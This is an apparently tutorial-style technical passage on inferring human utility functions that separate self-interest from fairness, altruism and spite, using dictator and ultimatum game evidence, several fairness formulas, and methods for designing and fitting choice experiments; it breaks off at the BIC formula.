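# Modelling fairness preferences alongside self-interest when inferring human utilities

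## Self-interest, fairness and the inference problem

Preference inference means estimating what people value from what they choose. Economists do it to predict behaviour, psychologists to measure differences between people, and AI developers so that a system can act on someone's behalf. It gets harder when a choice affects somebody else, because the choice then reflects both what the person wants for themselves and how they value what the other person gets. If someone receives 10 coins and gives 5 of them to a stranger, for example, at least four explanations fit the choice.

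The giver may be an altruist who values the stranger's gain for its own sake, or may dislike being ahead and give until the gap closes. The giver may also want to look generous to whoever is watching. Or the giver may have made a mistake, by misreading the rules or following a habit from daily life, where people often return favours.

Observing more gifts of the same kind would not show whether the giver is altruistic or dislikes inequality. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) notes that when the number of coins is fixed, each coin given to the stranger also narrows the gap, so both motives favour giving, at least up to the even split. The study therefore had people choose between pairs of splits in which the two payoffs varied independently. Most participants put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own roughly nine times more. Altruism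 alone would not lead someone with those weights to give away five coins, because they would lose far more utility from each coin than they gained from the stranger having it, so some other motive must explain much of such a gift.

### Terms and the choice rule

A utility function assigns a number to a situation, here a split of coins, to represent how much a person values it. *Self-interested utility* is how much the person values an outcome for what it brings to them alone. A person has a *social preference* if their choices depend on what others receive, which includes altruism, fairness, envy and spite. A *fairness preference* is a social preference about how outcomes or chances are distributed among people, rather than a simple wish for others to have more or less.

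*Reward* is a similar term to utility, used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent moves through a series of states, and each action in each state brings a numerical reward. The agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, though usually more than one will. *Preference learning* is the broader term for fitting a utility or a reward to choices, rankings or ratings.

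Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model a person's total reward as the sum of two terms. The first is the person's *intrinsic reward*, their name for the self-interested part. The second is the average intrinsic reward of the others in the group, multiplied by an altruism weight λ. A person with λ = 1 cares about the others' average welfare as much as their own, one with λ = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative λ gains when the others lose.

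People also choose inconsistently, so any inference needs a model of noise. The usual one is the softmax rule, which Stanley and colleagues take from Luce and McFadden. For a choice between options A and B,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{U(A) - U(B)}{\tau}\right)}$$

where U is the utility of an option and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. At a low τ the better option nearly always wins. At a very high τ the choice is close to a coin toss. Multiplying all utilities and τ by the same number changes nothing, so choices reveal utilities only relative to the noise.

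Suppose a wholly selfish person with 10 coins must either give away 5 (A) or keep them all (B). If utility equals the number of coins kept, U(A) = 5 and U(B) = 10. With τ = 5, the rule gives P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27, so this person gives away half the coins about 27% of the time, purely by error. With τ = 1, the probability falls below 1%.

One gift is therefore weak evidence against selfishness, but ten in a row are strong evidence. Under softmax, an egoist's chance of giving stays below one half at any temperature, so the chance of ten gifts in ten independent choices is below 1 in 1,000. Enough data can make random mistakes of this kind an implausible explanation. Systematic mistakes are harder to detect, because someone who always errs in the same direction makes the same choices as someone with a different utility function.

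The main difficulty is distinguishing motives that make the same choice equally likely. Suppose that an altruist and a person who dislikes being ahead would each give with probability 0.73, and an egoist with probability 0.27. Each gift then multiplies the odds of either one against the egoist by about 2.7 (0.73 divided by 0.27), but the odds between the altruist and the person who dislikes being ahead stay the same, however many gifts we observe. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it, so the giver's motive is not identifiable from this choice, even if it is repeated forever.

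### The two games

The coin example is a *dictator game*. One person, the dictator, chooses both people's payoffs, and the other has no move. A selfish dictator keeps everything, and many dictators do. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis put the average gift at about 28% of the money, but this average hides a cluster of even splits. In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) report that typically 20 to 30% of dictators give exactly half, few give more, and gifts just under half are often rarer than one would expect.

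Andreoni and Bernheim argue that people want to look fair. Dictators give less in double-blind experiments, where even the experimenter cannot link a gift to a giver, and they split evenly far more often when they meet the recipient face to face. Neither altruism nor a taste for fairness explains why an audience would matter. Andreoni and Bernheim therefore added a desire to appear fair to the model and tested it with a variant of the game in which chance sometimes overrides the dictator and imposes a low transfer. The recipient sees the amount but cannot tell whether the dictator chose it. A dictator who cares mainly about appearances can then give that same low amount without revealing the choice. The theory predicts that, as chance intervenes more often, fewer dictators will split evenly and more will give the low amount, and this is what happened in the experiment. The model still includes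 a taste for fairness, because people would gain nothing by signalling it if nobody had it.

The available options also affect giving. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and, according to the replication record in FORRT's *Dictator games*, found his results robust with one important exception: dictators give less when they can also take money from the other person. A fixed utility function over final payoffs has trouble explaining this, because someone who prefers giving two coins to giving none has no reason to reverse that ranking when a third option they don't use is added. Since gifts also depend on who is watching and which options are available, they are not a direct measure of concern for others.

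In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount and the proposer offers the smallest amount possible. Experiments thoroughly refute this prediction. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) reports that the vast majority of offers lie between 40 and 50% of the money, almost none lie below 20%, and responders frequently reject low offers. Their later survey, *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (2001), puts the probability of rejection at 0.4 to 0.6 for offers under 20%.

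The proposer's offer is poor evidence of generosity. If the responder rejects an offer of 1 coin in 10 half of the time, the proposer earns 4.5 coins on average, while an even split that the responder accepts earns 5. A selfish proposer who expects this will therefore offer a substantial share. Proposers offer substantially more in the ultimatum game than dictators give when nobody can reject, which supports this explanation.

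The responder's rejection is more informative. It costs the responder money, so it does not come from self-interest in a game that the two play only once. It also costs the proposer money, so it does not come from altruism. The remaining explanations are dislike of being behind, spite, or anger at the proposer. Anger plays some part. The survey describes an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders rejected the same 80:20 split significantly less often when the proposer's only alternative was 20:80 than when the proposer could have offered an even split.

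Roth and Erev, and separately Binmore, Gale and Samuelson, explain this behaviour without fairness, using learning models in which everyone cares only about money. Rejecting a tiny offer costs the responder very little, so responders are slow to learn not to do it, while proposers lose a lot from a rejection and quickly learn to offer more. In simulations, play often takes thousands of rounds to come near the selfish prediction. Fehr and Schmidt reply that a person choosing between some money and none does not need thousands of rounds to learn which is more. They also cite an Indonesian experiment in which subjects could earn three months' income, where proposers offered as much as they did at lower stakes and responders rejected only slightly less. Their reply is persuasive for responders but less so for the dictator's gift, which could be a habit carried over from ordinary life, although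 behaviour differs so much from one game to another that a single blanket habit is unlikely.

### Altruism and fairness in the strict sense

People commonly call both the generous dictator and the indignant responder "fair", but the word is too loose for inference. An altruist's utility rises with another person's payoff, regardless of who has more. A person with *inequity aversion* dislikes unequal payoffs and will give up some of their own money to reduce the inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's version, if a person's own payoff is held fixed, their utility is highest when the other person receives the same amount.

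Altruism and inequity aversion can lead to different choices when the other person already has at least as much. In the examples here, (5, 9) means 5 coins for oneself and 9 for the other person. Between (5, 5) and (5, 9), an altruist takes (5, 9) because it makes the other person better off and nobody worse off. An inequity-averse person takes (5, 5) because it is equal. A spiteful person also takes (5, 5), but would choose (9, 5) over (9, 9) to stay ahead, while an inequity-averse person would choose (9, 9). One person can have both altruistic and inequity-averse motives in some proportion, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), a paper on training artificial agents to cooperate, accordingly gives selfishness and fairness separate coefficients.

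In machine learning, "fairness" can also mean that classifiers treat groups equally, for instance by admitting them at equal rates. In *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Blandin and Kash (2024) infer this kind of fairness from experts' decisions. Equal treatment of groups is a different question from how one person values another's payoff.

### Why separate the parts

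A single utility function that reproduces a person's choices is enough for prediction only while the same people are involved. For example, a programmer might stay late every Thursday to help a struggling colleague. A single function may assign high utility to Thursday evenings at the office, and so predict that the programmer will keep staying late after the colleague has left. If self-interest and fairness are modelled separately, the self-interested utility carries over to the new situation and only the social part needs recalculating. Villin and Dimitrakakis rely on a strong form of this idea, in which a person's λ is the same whoever they are with. People are warmer to some colleagues than to others, so an estimate of λ from one group may not hold for another.

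Separating self-interest from concern for others also matters when adding up several people's utilities to choose for all of them. If Ann's utility already includes Ben's welfare, the sum counts Ben's welfare twice, and a person with many friends gets more weight than one with none.

Envy and spite also complicate inference. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that identical behaviour can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate. A system that cannot distinguish these motives may end up serving a harmful one. Stanley and colleagues found antisocial preferences to be more common than earlier estimates suggested. An assistant that learns only that its user prefers (5, 5) to (5, 9) cannot distinguish a principled egalitarian from somebody who enjoys seeing a rival get less, and its designer may want it to treat those two users differently.

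The most direct way to separate self-interest from fairness is to write a utility function with explicit fairness parameters and fit them to people's choices. Choices between lotteries can also help, because they show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, while choices between certain outcomes show little more than the order of preference. Lottery choices can also reveal whether the person cares about equal chances. Machine-learning practitioners often skip this separation and learn one reward function from all the choices or ratings together.

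## Choosing a formula for fairness

Fitting a utility formula to someone's choices can only estimate the parameters in the formula, so a motive without its own parameter distorts the estimates for other motives. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a formula with no altruism term, where concern for others shows up as inequality aversion. Let x be the person's own payoff in coins and y the other person's, and let the self-interested utility be x.

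### Weights for being behind and being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt subtract a penalty for inequality from the person's own payoff:

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - \beta \max(x - y, 0)$$

Only one penalty applies at a time. For someone with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the split (5, 9) is worth 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8, and (9, 5) is worth 9 − 0.4 × 4 = 7.4.

Fehr and Schmidt require 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α. Someone who is ahead with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a coin and handing it over. At β = 1 they would be willing to throw a coin away just to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A person who is behind will give up one coin if the other person loses at least (1 + α)/α coins as a result, which is 1.25 coins when α = 4.

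These limits suit the original paper's purpose better than they suit inference. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead (β < 0), but leave them out because they hardly affect the equilibrium of the games they study. An analyst who keeps the limit β ≥ 0 when fitting individuals will record such a person as having β = 0, as if they didn't care about being ahead. The condition β ≤ α is doubtful too, since Stanley and colleagues found the opposite ordering.

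Writing the formula separately for the two cases shows how much weight the other person's payoff gets:

$$U = \begin{cases} (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\, y & \text{if } x \ge y \\ (1+\alpha)\,x - \alpha\, y & \text{if } x < y \end{cases}$$

The weight on y is β when the person is ahead and −α when behind, and in both cases the two weights add up to 1. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), start from weights of this kind and let them take any value:

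$$U = (1-w)\,x + w\,y, \qquad w = \begin{cases} \rho - \theta m & \text{if } x \ge y \\ \sigma - \theta m & \text{if } x < y \end{cases}$$

Here m is 1 if the other person has misbehaved and 0 otherwise, so θ is how much misbehaviour reduces goodwill. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the special case where ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0.

The wider form covers people whom the narrower one excludes. If ρ and σ are both negative, the person is competitive and always wants the other to have less. If both are positive, with ρ at least as large as σ, the person wants everyone to have more but cares most about whoever has least. Charness and Rabin call these *social-welfare preferences*. Someone with a positive σ strictly prefers (5, 9) to (5, 5). Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot represent that preference, because α = 0 makes the person indifferent and any positive α makes them choose (5, 5). The omission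 matters in practice because about half of Charness and Rabin's subjects accepted a small loss to raise the total payoff, even when this increased inequality.

Dividing U by (1 − w) gives x + λy, where the altruism weight λ equals w/(1 − w). In the example with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, λ is about 0.67 when the person is ahead and −0.44 when they are behind. A model with a single λ, such as that of Villin and Dimitrakakis, uses the same value in both cases.

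### What the formula predicts in the two games

Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share s of a total of 1, with s below one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s, so acceptance is worth s − α(1 − 2s), while rejection is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects when

$$s < \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.8/2.6, or about 31% of the total. It is 20% for α = 1/3 and approaches 50% as α grows. The responder always accepts an offer of half or more, because removing an advantage is not worth losing the whole sum.

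Solving for α gives α = s/(1 − 2s), so an analyst can calculate α from a responder's threshold. The estimate is much less precise when the threshold is near an even split. A threshold of 30% implies α = 0.75, 40% implies α = 2, and 45% implies α = 4.5.

A dictator who gives away a share s of at most one half is ahead by 1 − 2s, and so has utility

$$U = (1 - s) - \beta(1 - 2s) = (1 - \beta) + (2\beta - 1)s$$

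This is a straight line in s. If β is below 0.5, it slopes down and the dictator gives nothing. If β is above 0.5, it slopes up and the dictator gives half, but no more, because beyond half the dictator loses money and falls behind. Intermediate gifts are optimal only when β is exactly 0.5, yet real dictators often choose them. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 60% gave something between nothing and half, and they accept that the data refute the linear prediction.

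Noise can hide this failure. With 10 coins and β = 0.45, giving away a coin lowers the dictator's utility by only 0.1. At τ = 1, the softmax odds of keeping everything against giving half are only about 1.6 to 1, and the gifts in between are almost as likely. Fitting the linear formula can therefore make somebody who steadily gives three coins look like a nearly indifferent person who chooses at random.

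Some settings give no information about α and β. For groups, Fehr and Schmidt average the two penalties over all the other people. They apply this version to a market experiment by Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir, in which nine proposers made simultaneous offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. In all four countries studied, the responder was getting the whole sum after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this outcome follows for any values of the players' α and β. No proposer can prevent inequality by holding back, so even a very fair-minded one does better by outbidding the rest, and tough bargaining in such a market is not evidence of selfishness.

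### Formulas that allow intermediate gifts

Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the gap. Squaring the gap, for instance, gives the dictator utility (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s)², which is highest at s = 1/2 − 1/(8β) when β is above 0.25. A dictator with β = 0.5 gives a quarter of the total.

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, use a different measure of inequality. In their model people care about their own payoff and about their relative standing, meaning their share of the total, x/(x + y) for two people. For a given own payoff, utility is highest when the share is equal. The theory leaves the exact function open, and one simple choice is

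$$U = x - b\left(\frac{x}{x+y} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where b is the strength of the concern for relative standing. If the total is fixed, this is the squared-gap formula with a rescaled parameter, so ordinary dictator games cannot distinguish the two. They differ when the total varies. The gap is 4 coins in both (5, 9) and (50, 54), but the person holds 36% of the total in the first and 48% in the second, so inequality matters far less there if people care about shares.

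The two curved formulas do not easily explain why many dictators give exactly half. The penalty is flat around an even split, so taking one more small coin barely increases the penalty, and a dictator who wants money will always take it. Fehr and Schmidt raise this objection against Ockenfels and Bolton, but it also applies to a purely squared version of Fehr and Schmidt's penalty. A penalty with both a linear and a squared part allows even splits and smaller gifts, but it needs an extra parameter.

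The share formula has another weakness in larger groups. It depends only on a person's own payoff and the group's total, so it ignores how the others divide the rest. In a group of three, (5, 5, 5) and (5, 9, 1) are then equally good for the first person. Charness and Rabin found that their subjects did care how money was distributed among other people.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, drop the comparison between people and treat the other's payoff as something the dictator can buy. Their formula has *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), a standard form in consumer theory:

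$$U = \left(a\,x^{k} + (1-a)\,y^{k}\right)^{1/k}$$

The parameter a measures selfishness, and k, which is at most 1, sets how readily the person trades one payoff for the other. With a = 1 the person cares only about their own payoff. With k = 1 and a = 1/2 they maximise the total payoff, and as k falls towards minus infinity they care only about whoever has less. The formula covers the range from efficiency to equality, and 43% of Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects fitted one of these three cases exactly.

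To estimate both parameters, the analyst has to vary how much the recipient gains for each point the giver gives up. Andreoni and Miller did this by asking subjects to divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two people, for example 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. Take one person with a = 0.9 and k = −1, and another with a = 0.63 and k = 0.5. If tokens are worth the same to both people, each passes on about 15 of 60. If passed tokens are worth double, the first passes on about 11 and the second about 24. The first keeps more tokens while the recipient still gets more points than before, and the second passes on more because each token now gives the recipient more.

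CES cannot represent envy or spite, because U never falls when y rises. Andreoni and Miller tested for these motives by fixing how many points each person had and letting the subject choose the value of every point, from 0 to 10 cents. A subject with 10 points, facing somebody with 130, could choose 10 cents, which gave the subject $1 and the other person $13, or a lower value such as 6 cents, which gave them $0.60 and $7.80 respectively. Of the 34 subjects who faced choices like this, 8 gave up money at least once, which no CES function can fit.

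### One angle for a person

Psychologists often summarise a person's social preference with a single number, the *social value orientation* (SVO) angle. Suppose the available splits lie on a circle, with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Someone who maximises x + λy chooses the point that lies in the direction (1, λ) from the centre, so the tangent of the angle is λ. A selfish person is at 0°, a person who weighs both payoffs equally is at 45°, and a competitive person has a negative angle. In the common slider version by Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, people make six choices and the researcher computes

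$$\text{angle} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{y} - 50}{\bar{x} - 50}\right)$$

from the average payoffs to the other person and to oneself.

A single angle works well for someone whose λ is the same in every situation, but the λ of the person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 depends on whether they are ahead or behind. Their angle is about 34° in choices where they are ahead, which counts as prosocial by the usual cut-offs, and about −24° in choices where they are behind, which counts as competitive. Their average angle depends on how many choices of each kind the test contains.

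### Altruism mixed with inequity aversion

Since many people probably have both motives, it is tempting to add an altruism term λy to Fehr and Schmidt's formula and estimate λ, α and β together. With two people and linear terms, this cannot work. The three parameters affect choices only through two weights,

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda + \beta}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\lambda - \alpha}{1 + \lambda}$$

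and many combinations give the same pair. For example, a person with no altruism, α = 0 and β = 0.5 has ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0. So does a person with λ = 0.25, α = 0.25 and β = 0.375. The second person's utilities are all 1.25 times the first person's, a difference that the temperature absorbs. No collection of two-person splits could tell them apart, however varied. Pure altruists and purely inequity-averse people remain distinguishable, because σ is positive for one and negative for the other, but the proportions in a mixture are not identifiable.

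Stanley and colleagues avoid this by raising every payoff and every gap to a power γ:

$$U = V_s x^{\gamma} + V_o y^{\gamma} - \alpha \max(y-x,0)^{\gamma} - \beta \max(x-y,0)^{\gamma}$$

where V_s and V_o are the weights on the person's own payoff and the other's. When γ differs from 1, the gap terms are no longer combinations of the payoff terms, so varied data can separate altruism from inequity aversion. This is the starting point for the seven-parameter function that they selected from 526 candidates. The separation relies on the assumed curve being right, however, and it becomes weak when γ is close to 1. For someone who only wants to remove the social part and keep the self-interested part, the ambiguity is harmless, because x is the self-interested part in either reading. It matters to someone who wants to keep a person's altruism but discard their envy.

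### Intentions

All the formulas above, apart from the term θm, depend only on who ends up with what. This leaves out the effect of the proposer's alternatives, which was large in the 80:20 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher. Responders rejected an offer of 2 points in 10 about 44% of the time if the proposer could have split evenly, 27% if the alternative was to keep 2 and offer 8, 18% if there was no real alternative, and 9% if the alternative was to keep everything.

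The responder chooses between the same two outcomes in every version of the game, so a formula based only on outcomes predicts the same rejection rate in each. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder rejects a 20% offer if α is above 1/3. An analyst using that formula would estimate that 44% of people have an α above 1/3 based on one version of the game, but 9% based on another.

In an experiment by Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, the proposer chose the offer in one condition, and a random device chose it in the other, so the proposer was not responsible for it. Some responders rejected low offers even from the random device, so dislike of being behind is a real motive. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer. However, Fehr and Schmidt also cite two studies by Bolton, Brandts and co-authors that found no effect of intentions.

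Rabin's 1993 theory models intentions explicitly. People want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, and they judge kindness by comparing what the other person gave them with what that person could have given. The kindness score is how far the actual payoff falls above or below the midpoint between the best and worst efficient payoffs on offer, divided by the range. If the responder would accept either offer, giving 2 when 5 was possible scores (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5, and giving 2 when the alternative was 0 scores (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5. This fits the highest and lowest rejection rates. But giving 2 when 8 was possible also scores −0.5, although responders objected to it much less than to the refusal of an even split. A later model by Falk and Fischbacher handles this case better because it assumes people resent a refusal to share equally more than a refusal to take the smaller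 share.

Such theories are hard to fit because utility depends on what each person believes about the other's plans, and the analyst rarely observes those beliefs. Rabin's version also covers only two players who move at the same time. In a game where one player moves first, it allows the second to cooperate even after the first has defected, which people almost never do.

Charness and Rabin's θ is a cruder but more usable substitute. They tested it by giving a subject the same two options after the other player had passed up different alternatives or had made no choice. Subjects became less willing to sacrifice for a player who had acted selfishly, and more willing to destroy that player's payoff. Kind treatment did little to increase generosity, so the formula has a term for misbehaviour but not for kindness. The analyst must decide in advance what counts as misbehaviour, and a wrong decision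 biases the estimates of all three parameters.

Ultimatum games alone cannot separate θ from σ. If a low offer counts as misbehaviour, the rejection threshold is the one derived above with θ − σ in place of α. Someone who dislikes being behind (σ = −0.8, θ = 0) therefore rejects exactly the same offers as someone who only dislikes being mistreated (σ = 0, θ = 0.8). Offers from a random device would distinguish them, because the second person would accept every positive one. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their α may partly reflect a reaction to intentions. An α estimated from rejections should not be applied to inequality that nobody chose.

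### Which formula to use

| Formula | Parameters | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | α, β | Rejected offers, even splits | Helping someone who is already ahead; intermediate gifts, unless the penalty is curved |
| Own payoff and own share | Strength and shape of the concern for an equal share | Intermediate gifts, inequality relative to the total | Exactly even gifts, concern for how others divide the rest |
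| CES | a, k | Response to the price of giving, the range from efficiency to equality | Envy, spite, rejected offers |
| Weights ahead and behind | ρ, σ, θ | Altruism, inequity aversion, competitiveness, withdrawal of goodwill | Intermediate gifts, the mix of altruism and inequity aversion |
| SVO angle | One angle | Overall concern for the other person | Different concern when ahead and when behind |
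| Rabin's kindness | Beliefs about plans | Different reactions to the same offer | Groups, moves in sequence |

Charness and Rabin's form without limits on ρ and σ is the best default for choices between fixed splits. It has no more parameters than Fehr and Schmidt's when θ is zero, and it lets us infer from the signs of the estimates whether the person is inequity-averse, rather than assume it. The θ term is worth adding only if the data include both people who were mistreated and people who were not.

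Fehr and Schmidt's version is easier to use for predicting how groups of people will play bargaining games, because researchers have already worked out its predictions for those games and its rejection threshold is a single fraction. CES is the natural choice when people decide how much to give at different prices, provided the analyst first checks for people who pay to reduce another's payoff. The share formula suits cases such as a bonus pool, where people know the total and their own part of it but not what each other person received. The SVO angle is quick to measure and good enough for comparing the general goodwill of two groups, but it is too coarse for predicting what one person will do after falling behind.

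## Designing choices that tell the motives apart, and fitting them

An analyst can tell altruists from inequity-averse people only by offering choices where their utility formulas predict different decisions. The most common design, dividing a fixed sum, includes very few such choices.

### Why a fixed sum hides the motive

Suppose a dictator divides 10 coins and keeps x, so that the other person gets 10 − x. An altruist's utility is

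$$U = x + \lambda(10 - x) = 10\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,x$$

An inequity-averse dictator who keeps at least half has

$$U = x - \beta(2x - 10) = 10\beta + (1-2\beta)\,x$$

Both are straight lines in x, and the constants do not affect choices. The slopes are equal when λ = 2β, so an altruist with λ = 0.8 and an inequity-averse person with β = 0.4 choose every such split with the same probability. People with different slopes can also have the same choice probabilities, because the softmax rule depends on the slope divided by τ. An altruist with λ = 0.4 has a slope of 0.6, and at τ = 3 has the same choice probabilities as somebody with β = 0.4 at τ = 1.

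Splits that leave the dictator with less than half help a little in telling the motives apart. In these splits, the inequity-averse person's slope rises to 1 + 2α, which is 2.6 for α = 0.8, while the altruist's stays at 0.6. But both still prefer to keep more, so they differ only in how often they choose the worse option by mistake. To use that difference, the analyst has to assume τ is the same on both sides of the even split.

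A good design has to vary the total and also put the person behind some of the time. As long as the person stays ahead, both types welcome an extra coin for the other person. They disagree only when the other person already has at least as much, as in the choice between (5, 5) and (5, 9).

### Two questions compared

Take an inequity-averse person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, and an altruist with λ = 0.4, both with τ = 1. Offer each of them (5, 5) or (6, 2). The inequity-averse person values the splits at 5 and 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, and the altruist at 7 and 6.8. Both lean towards the even split:

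$$P(\text{even} \mid \text{inequity-averse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.65, \qquad P(\text{even} \mid \text{altruist}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

If someone chooses (5, 5), the evidence favours inequity aversion by 0.65/0.55, or only about 1.2 to 1.

Now suppose the choice is between (3, 3) and (4, 9). The inequity-averse person values these at 3 and 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, and chooses (3, 3) with probability 0.953. The altruist values them at 4.2 and 7.6, and chooses (3, 3) with probability 0.032. Either choice is therefore informative, since (3, 3) favours inequity aversion by about 29 to 1 and (4, 9) favours altruism by about 20 to 1.

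Bayes' rule combines the answers by multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{inequity-averse} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{altruist} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{P(\text{inequity-averse})}{P(\text{altruist})} \times \frac{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{inequity-averse})}{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{altruist})}$$

If the two types start out equally likely, choosing (5, 5) over (6, 2) raises the probability of inequity aversion from 50% to 54%. If the person also chooses (3, 3) over (4, 9), it rises to 97%. That one choice of (3, 3) provides as much evidence as about 21 choices of (5, 5) over (6, 2).

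However, a competitive person also prefers (3, 3) to (4, 9). The table therefore adds a competitive type, with U = x − 0.4y, and an egoist, with U = x, and gives each of the four types a prior probability of 25%.

| Type | Chance of (5, 5) over (6, 2) | Chance of (3, 3) over (4, 9) | Probability of the type after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | 0.65 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Altruist | 0.55 | 0.03 | 2% |
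| Egoist | 0.27 | 0.27 | 9% |
| Competitive | 0.10 | 0.80 | 10% |

Choosing (3, 3) over (4, 9) favours inequity aversion over competitiveness by only 1.2 to 1, while choosing (5, 5) over (6, 2) favours it by 6.5 to 1. A question that barely distinguishes one pair of motives can be the best one for distinguishing another. The analyst needs at least one question that clearly distinguishes each pair of motives that matters.

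Researchers can rank candidate questions before collecting any data. The score for each question is the average log likelihood ratio over the possible answers, weighted by the probability that an inequity-averse person would give each one. Against the altruist, the average is 0.019 for the choice between (5, 5) and (6, 2) and 3.08 for the choice between (3, 3) and (4, 9), which is about 160 times as much evidence per choice. The ranking depends on a guess about τ. At τ = 3, choosing (3, 3) over (4, 9) favours inequity aversion by only 3 to 1, so three such choices provide as much evidence as one does at τ = 1.

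### Fitting the weights

The types so far had known weights, but the analyst usually has to estimate the weights from many choices. The analyst can randomise the questions instead of picking them by hand. Stanley and colleagues drew all four payoffs in a pair of splits at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible pairs. Only 85 of these have the same total in both splits, and 25 of those 85 offer two identical splits. Random pairs waste some questions, but they also cover motives the analyst did not think of.

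For each candidate set of weights θ, the analyst then calculates how probable the person's actual choices were and adds up the logarithms:

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta)$$

The best estimate is the θ with the highest total. The total can have several local peaks, so Stanley and colleagues searched widely at random, then climbed uphill from the best result.

This search has no unique answer until the analyst fixes the scale, because multiplying all the weights and τ by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The analyst can set the weight on the person's own payoff to 1, as Fehr and Schmidt do, so that τ is measured in the person's own coins, but this excludes people who prefer less for themselves. Another remedy is to set τ to 1, but then consistent people get larger weights than erratic ones, and comparing raw altruism weights across people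 confuses generosity with consistency. Stanley and colleagues left both free and added a small penalty, which keeps the weights from drifting but introduces a slight bias. With any of these remedies, only ratios of weights are meaningful.

### Individuals, groups or types

The analyst also has to decide whose weights to estimate. Fitting each person separately respects their differences but leaves few choices per estimate. Pooling everybody gives a precise answer that may describe nobody. A finite mixture model is a compromise, which assumes a small number of types and estimates the weights θ and the population share s of each. The likelihood of person i's choices is then

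$$L_i = \sum_j s_j \prod_t P(\text{choice}_{it} \mid \theta_j)$$

where j runs over the types. Bayes' rule afterwards gives the probability that each person belongs to each type, as in the table above.

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) compared all three approaches on the choices of 174 Swiss university students. Their formula resembles Charness and Rabin's, with separate weights for being ahead and behind and further terms for kind and unkind treatment. In the pooled estimate, a person who is ahead would pay up to 33 cents to raise the other's payoff by $1. The altruism weight λ is the most a person would pay for each unit the other gains, so here it is 0.33.

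The mixture model found three types. Strong altruists, about 40% of the students, would pay 86 cents when ahead and 19 cents when behind. Moderate altruists, about 50%, would pay 15 and 7 cents. The remaining 10% would pay to reduce the other person's income when behind, and were otherwise selfish. The pooled estimate does not show this last group at all, because it treats their choices as random mistakes. The model found no purely selfish type, although in simulations the method did find one when it was present. The three types predicted the later behaviour of 160 people almost as well as individual estimates did, using 12 preference parameters instead of 640.

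### Checking the method on simulated people

Before trusting any estimate, the analyst should run a *parameter recovery* test. This involves simulating how people with known weights would answer the planned questions, fitting the model to those simulated choices and comparing the estimated weights with the known ones.

Stanley and colleagues used their seven-parameter formula to simulate 73 people making 60 choices each. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for altruism, 0.83 for the weight on one's own payoff, 0.71 for α, 0.60 for β, and between 0.37 and 0.67 for the exponents. At 0.60, true differences in β account for only about 36% of the variation in the estimates. The average correlation across all seven parameters was 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the best three-parameter formula.

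These correlations would probably be lower for real people. The simulated weights were spread evenly over the permitted range from −1 to 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.58. The real participants' fitted altruism weights had a standard deviation of only 0.27, and it is harder to rank people who are closer together. Group averages are more reliable. When Stanley and colleagues simulated copies of their participants and fitted them again, the average β was off by only 0.03 standard deviations. Sixty choices per person are therefore enough to estimate a group's average β but not to say much about one person's.

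### The search through 526 formulas

The 73 real participants were undergraduates who played online in groups of four to eight. They took turns choosing between two splits and predicting what another player would choose, and gave about 120 responses each. Stanley and colleagues built 526 formulas by switching 17 features on and off, such as an altruism term or separate exponents. They ranked them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

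$$\text{BIC} = p \ln(n) - 2\log L$$

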